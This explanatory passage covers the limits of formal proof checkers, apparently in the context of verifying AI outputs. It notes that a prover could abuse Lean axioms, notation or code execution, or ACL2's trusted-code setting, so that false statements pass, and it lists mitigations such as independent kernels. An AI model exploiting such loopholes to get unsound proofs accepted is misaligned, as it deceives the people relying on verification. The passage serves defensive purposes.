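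Real proof checkers also have features that a prover could abuse. Lean allows authors to add axioms, invent notation and run code while it processes a file, so a statement can look familiar but mean something else. ACL2, another proof checker, has a setting for trusted code that lets a user make it accept that 1 + 1 = 3. Developers can reduce these risks by writing the main statement themselves, listing every axiom the proof uses and rechecking the finished proof with a separate kernel. A mistake in the kernel could still let a false theorem through, but such mistakes are far easier to look for in a small program than in a neural network.

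Most questions that people put to weak verifiers have no agreed formal statement. Nobody has defined in Lean what it means for research to show that caffeine helps students learn, or for a passage to support one answer better than another. For other questions, people can formalise only part of what they care about. A program that controls a nuclear reactor may have a correct proof that it keeps the temperature below a limit, but that proof relies on a formal description of how the reactor heats and cools. Lean can't check whether the description matches the real reactor, so engineers have to.
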